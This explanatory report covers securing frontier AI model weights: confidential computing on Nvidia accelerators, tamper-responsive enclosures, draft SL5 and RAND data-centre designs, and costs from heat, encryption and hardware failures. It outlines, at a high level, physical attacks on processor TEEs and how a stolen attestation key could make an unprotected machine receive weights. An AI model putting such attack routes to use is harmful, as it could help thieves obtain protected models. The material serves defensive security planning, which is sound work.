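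The coverage has grown with each generation of chips. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025) list a single Blackwell GPU, or eight of the older Hopper GPUs, among the configurations supported in August 2025. Neither would be enough for the 2 TB model, which needs eleven accelerators. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, including the links between them. VentureBeat gives the speed of those links as 3.6 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU, twice the Blackwell figure. Nvidia reports that the protection caused minimal slowdown when it served the Qwen 3.5 language model on Blackwell chips.

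Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece it together from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component, a software driver, is open source. The paper describes security weaknesses, which were reported to Nvidia, and offers only informed guesses about some parts that couldn't be tested.

Thiergart and colleagues identify two further gaps. Blackwell relies on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so the accelerator isn't secure unless that processor is. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to enforce an approved order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design.

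For an owner worried about intruders, the biggest gap is still the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks. The vendors probably exclude them because their usual customers rent computers from a cloud company and mostly want protection from its software and staff. In 2025, researchers defeated the TEEs of Intel and AMD by connecting inexpensive hardware between a server's processor and its memory, in attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In some cases they extracted the secret keys that the processors use to sign attestation reports.

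A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen copy of one server's memory, because an attacker can use the signing key to make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. The key service in step 3 may then send that computer the key to the weights. The owner can make this harder by accepting reports only from specific machines it knows are in its own building.

The attacks also mean that a tamper response has to stop the machine from passing attestation as well as wipe the weights. Otherwise, intruders who trigger the wipe by opening a server can install their own hardware and restart the server, which can then request the weights again. Many accelerators can't overwrite their identity keys like ordinary memory because the keys are fused into the chip at the factory. The key service should therefore also remove the machine from its list as soon as an alarm arrives or the machine stops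 reporting that it is intact.

### What the new designs require

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection wherever confidential data exists unencrypted, not just around the small component that holds an accelerator's keys. They leave the method to each organisation, and say only that responses to tampering "may include zeroization of sensitive data". A data centre could therefore meet the draft standard without any self-destructing hardware.

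Several of the other controls would make a tamper response more effective. Accelerators would keep their keys in a dedicated component that the server can't read, and would encrypt everything they send each other. At least two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone is in the secure area. Racks that process the most sensitive models would have radio shielding.

The draft also adopts the US government's alarm rules for rooms that hold intelligence material. Guards have to respond within 5 minutes if the material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. That is fast enough to stop someone from wheeling out a rack, but an intruder with a working connection could copy an accelerator's memory in about three seconds, so the building's alarm would need to trigger the erasure directly.

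It isn't clear whether suitable accelerators will exist by 2028 or 2029, the task force's target. Such features take years to design, and the SL5 draft urges AI companies to approach chip makers while the next chips are still being designed. Other standards are also in progress. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for Security Level 3, and a framework from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

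RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes a different approach, removing as many features from the building as possible. It describes SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as intended. RAND says such a facility could be built today with proven technology. Because the facility would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

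*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation by a RAND researcher and a consultant, sets out similar choices. Comer and Young settle on custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and hardly any staff on site, and they accept intermittent service with delays.

These choices would suit self-erasing hardware well. If users can wait, a false trigger does much less harm, so the owner can set the sensors to react to weaker evidence. If almost nobody has a reason to be in the room, an alarm is also more likely to be real. However, nobody is there to press a button or replace a broken part. A key lease would also be awkward, because each renewal needs a request and an answer, which have to travel in opposite directions through separate diodes.

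A more ambitious proposal is to build a new device, a "secure weight module", which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure, much as an HSM does with keys. Its accelerator would have no operating system and could only run a finished model. The owner could write the weights to the module's memory only once, and fixed circuits would keep them from reaching the outputs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with AI and security experts, reports that the experts ranked the module eighth in importance.

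Extending an HSM in this way is hard because most HSMs contain fairly simple chips, while this module would need something like a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues want it to lose less than 10% of its speed. They also think it needs stronger tamper protection than FIPS 140-3 requires, because that standard wasn't explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to 4 years, and the complete module is probably several years away. Even with the finished module, someone could train an imitation of the protected model on that model's answers.

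### What AI companies have deployed

Little public information is available about real installations. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to the servers that run their models, but warn of a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Most of the effort concerns finished models, although training servers hold equally valuable checkpoints. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets out an intention to use confidential computing for its highest-risk models, but does not show that it is in use.

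No AI company seems to have said publicly that it surrounds its accelerators with sensors that trigger erasure. Companies have reasons to keep such measures secret, so their silence is only weak evidence that none exist. Stray copies of weights also apparently remain a problem. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects companies to restrict them to data centres over time.

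Nvidia also wants to let AI companies run their models in customers' buildings. Its reference architecture uses confidential computing to give the model's owner exclusive control of the weights, while the customer controls the data. This might protect the weights from a customer who attacks only through software, but a dishonest customer could also open the server and work on it in private for as long as they like.

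### Heat, cables and failed parts

A conventional HSM is small and fairly cool, so its manufacturer can wrap it in a fine mesh and seal it in resin. An accelerator can give off 1,200 watts. A rack of 72 gives off

72 × 1,200 watts = 86,400 watts

from the accelerators alone. To carry that away with water that warms up by 10 °C, the cooling system has to pump about two litres per second through the rack. Every enclosure therefore needs a way to let a lot of heat out without letting a probe in.

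Petrie and Aarne, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider putting the barrier between the chip and its cooler. Suppose the heat passes through 16 square centimetres of silicon and then a plastic foil 0.1 mm thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. The temperature difference across the foil would be

(1,200 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C,

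which would destroy the chip. Metal conducts heat hundreds of times better, but a mesh also needs insulation between its tracks.

The alternative is to enclose the cooler too. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could monitor the foam's exact shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar layer, or the coolant could circulate only inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no open pipe leads to the chips. Nobody seems to have published tests of these ideas on a working accelerator.

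Power and data cables have to cross the boundary too. Encryption can protect the data, at a price that depends on the amount. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES encryption takes roughly 75 operations per byte. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second and exchanges up to 900 GB per second with other accelerators, so encrypting that traffic would take

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

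of its computing power. Traffic to the rest of the server would take about 0.5%, and encrypting the H100's main memory about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits might lower these figures. The memory figure is roughly the price of replacing the emergency overwrite with a key erasure.

Broken parts may be a bigger obstacle than heat. The best-known public failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and described the results in 2024. In 54 days, it counted 148 unexpected interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. That works out at

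(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

per accelerator per year. Some of these faults may have needed only a restart, and newer chips may be more or less reliable, so the true replacement rate could be quite different. But even a few per cent a year is a lot for a device that nobody is supposed to open.

### Chip, tray, rack or building

Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures ranging in size from a single chip to an entire data centre. The figures below use Meta's failure rate and assume 192 GB of memory per accelerator, with the 2 TB model spread over as few accelerators as possible.

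| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Failures a year | How much of the model is inside | What needs encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 0.09 | Under a tenth | All traffic between accelerators |
| Tray | 4 | 0.36 | Under two fifths | Traffic between trays |
| Rack | 72 | 6.5 | All of it | Traffic between racks |
| Building | 10,000 | About 900 | Every copy on site | Traffic leaving the building |

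A small enclosure limits how much of the model a thief can get from one break-in. To collect the whole model, a thief would have to open eleven chip packages without triggering the protection in any of them, probably with equipment such as a focused ion beam. But the chip's manufacturer would have to build the protection in, which could take years. The accelerators must also share keys to communicate. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each accelerator uses one key for everything it sends, so a thief who breaks into one accelerator can also read what others send to it. The other accelerators should therefore change their keys after an alarm.

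A rack-sized enclosure is easier to design because it can fit around standard equipment and doesn't depend on the details of one chip. Fewer enclosures could also be triggered by mistake, though each mistake would stop 72 accelerators. However, the enclosure has a much larger surface to defend, and one of its 72 accelerators fails about every eight weeks.

The owner could leave the failed parts in place and include spares from the start. At a 9% failure rate, an accelerator has about a 75% chance of lasting three years, so keeping 72 in service for that long would take

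72 ÷ 0.75 = 96

accelerators on average, a third more than the rack needs. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate 1% to 2% of extra cost in normal circumstances, 5% if regulators demanded it, and 20% with strong support from the top. Opening the rack once a year would cut the requirement to about seven spares, or 10%. The spares also have to be able to take over. This is fairly simple in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, but harder in Google's grids of chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

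If the owner opens the rack, erasing the keys first makes this safer. Staff move the work to another rack, erase the keys and weights, and confirm the erasure before anyone unlocks the door, so the technician works on a machine with no secrets in it. Reloading the model afterwards takes minutes. The technician could still leave something behind, such as a tiny recording device, which is why Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can open again. An owner who opens a rack needs to inspect it before releasing the keys to it.

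If the enclosure is a whole building, its walls, guards and cameras form the boundary, and ordinary maintenance can continue inside. But everyone who works there is also inside the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues list the choice between rack, room and building as an open question. The owner can also combine them, for example by putting self-erasing racks inside a guarded building.

### Guards or self-destruction

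How much protection the hardware must provide by itself depends on who controls the building. Petrie and Aarne designed their enclosures for accelerators whose owners might want to break rules on AI development, such as a country that has signed a treaty. Those owners control the guards, the cameras and the power supply. Seals and inspections may be enough to deter owners who fear getting caught, but if owners are prepared to break the rules openly, evidence of tampering comes too late, and the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before they can get around its controls. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available now.

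Yonatan Cale, in *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, considers accelerators kept in something like a military base. Someone could still break in, take a GPU and defeat its protection, but Cale assumes that putting it to good use would take months. By then the other side would have noticed and responded, perhaps by going to war. The tamper protection would only need to slow the thief down. Its designers wouldn't have to find every flaw in advance, and technicians could open the box for repairs. But the plan depends on noticing the breach, even if someone has hacked the cameras, and on responding seriously.

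Cale's argument is about stolen accelerators, and it is weaker for stolen weights. A thief who has copied the model can send it abroad within hours, and discovering the theft doesn't get the copy back. The argument is still useful because guards reduce how long the enclosure has to resist. If they reach the rack within five minutes of an alarm, an enclosure that resists for half an hour may be enough against a burglar, whereas one in a hostile country might have to resist for years. The shorter time would allow simpler hardware that staff can repair. Guards wouldn't help much against an employee they let in every day, or against soldiers who overpower them, so the accelerators should still erase their weights at the first sign of tampering.

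Plans for checking on owners who don't trust each other also use guards. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes access control, guarding and inspection a precondition, and doesn't rely on seals or physical unclonable functions as the only defence against tampering. This is possible because the parties jointly monitor the site. An AI company whose model runs on a customer's premises usually has no guards of its own there. If the customer might be an attacker, the company has to either trust an enclosure that the customer can study in private for years or keep its most valuable weights out of that building.
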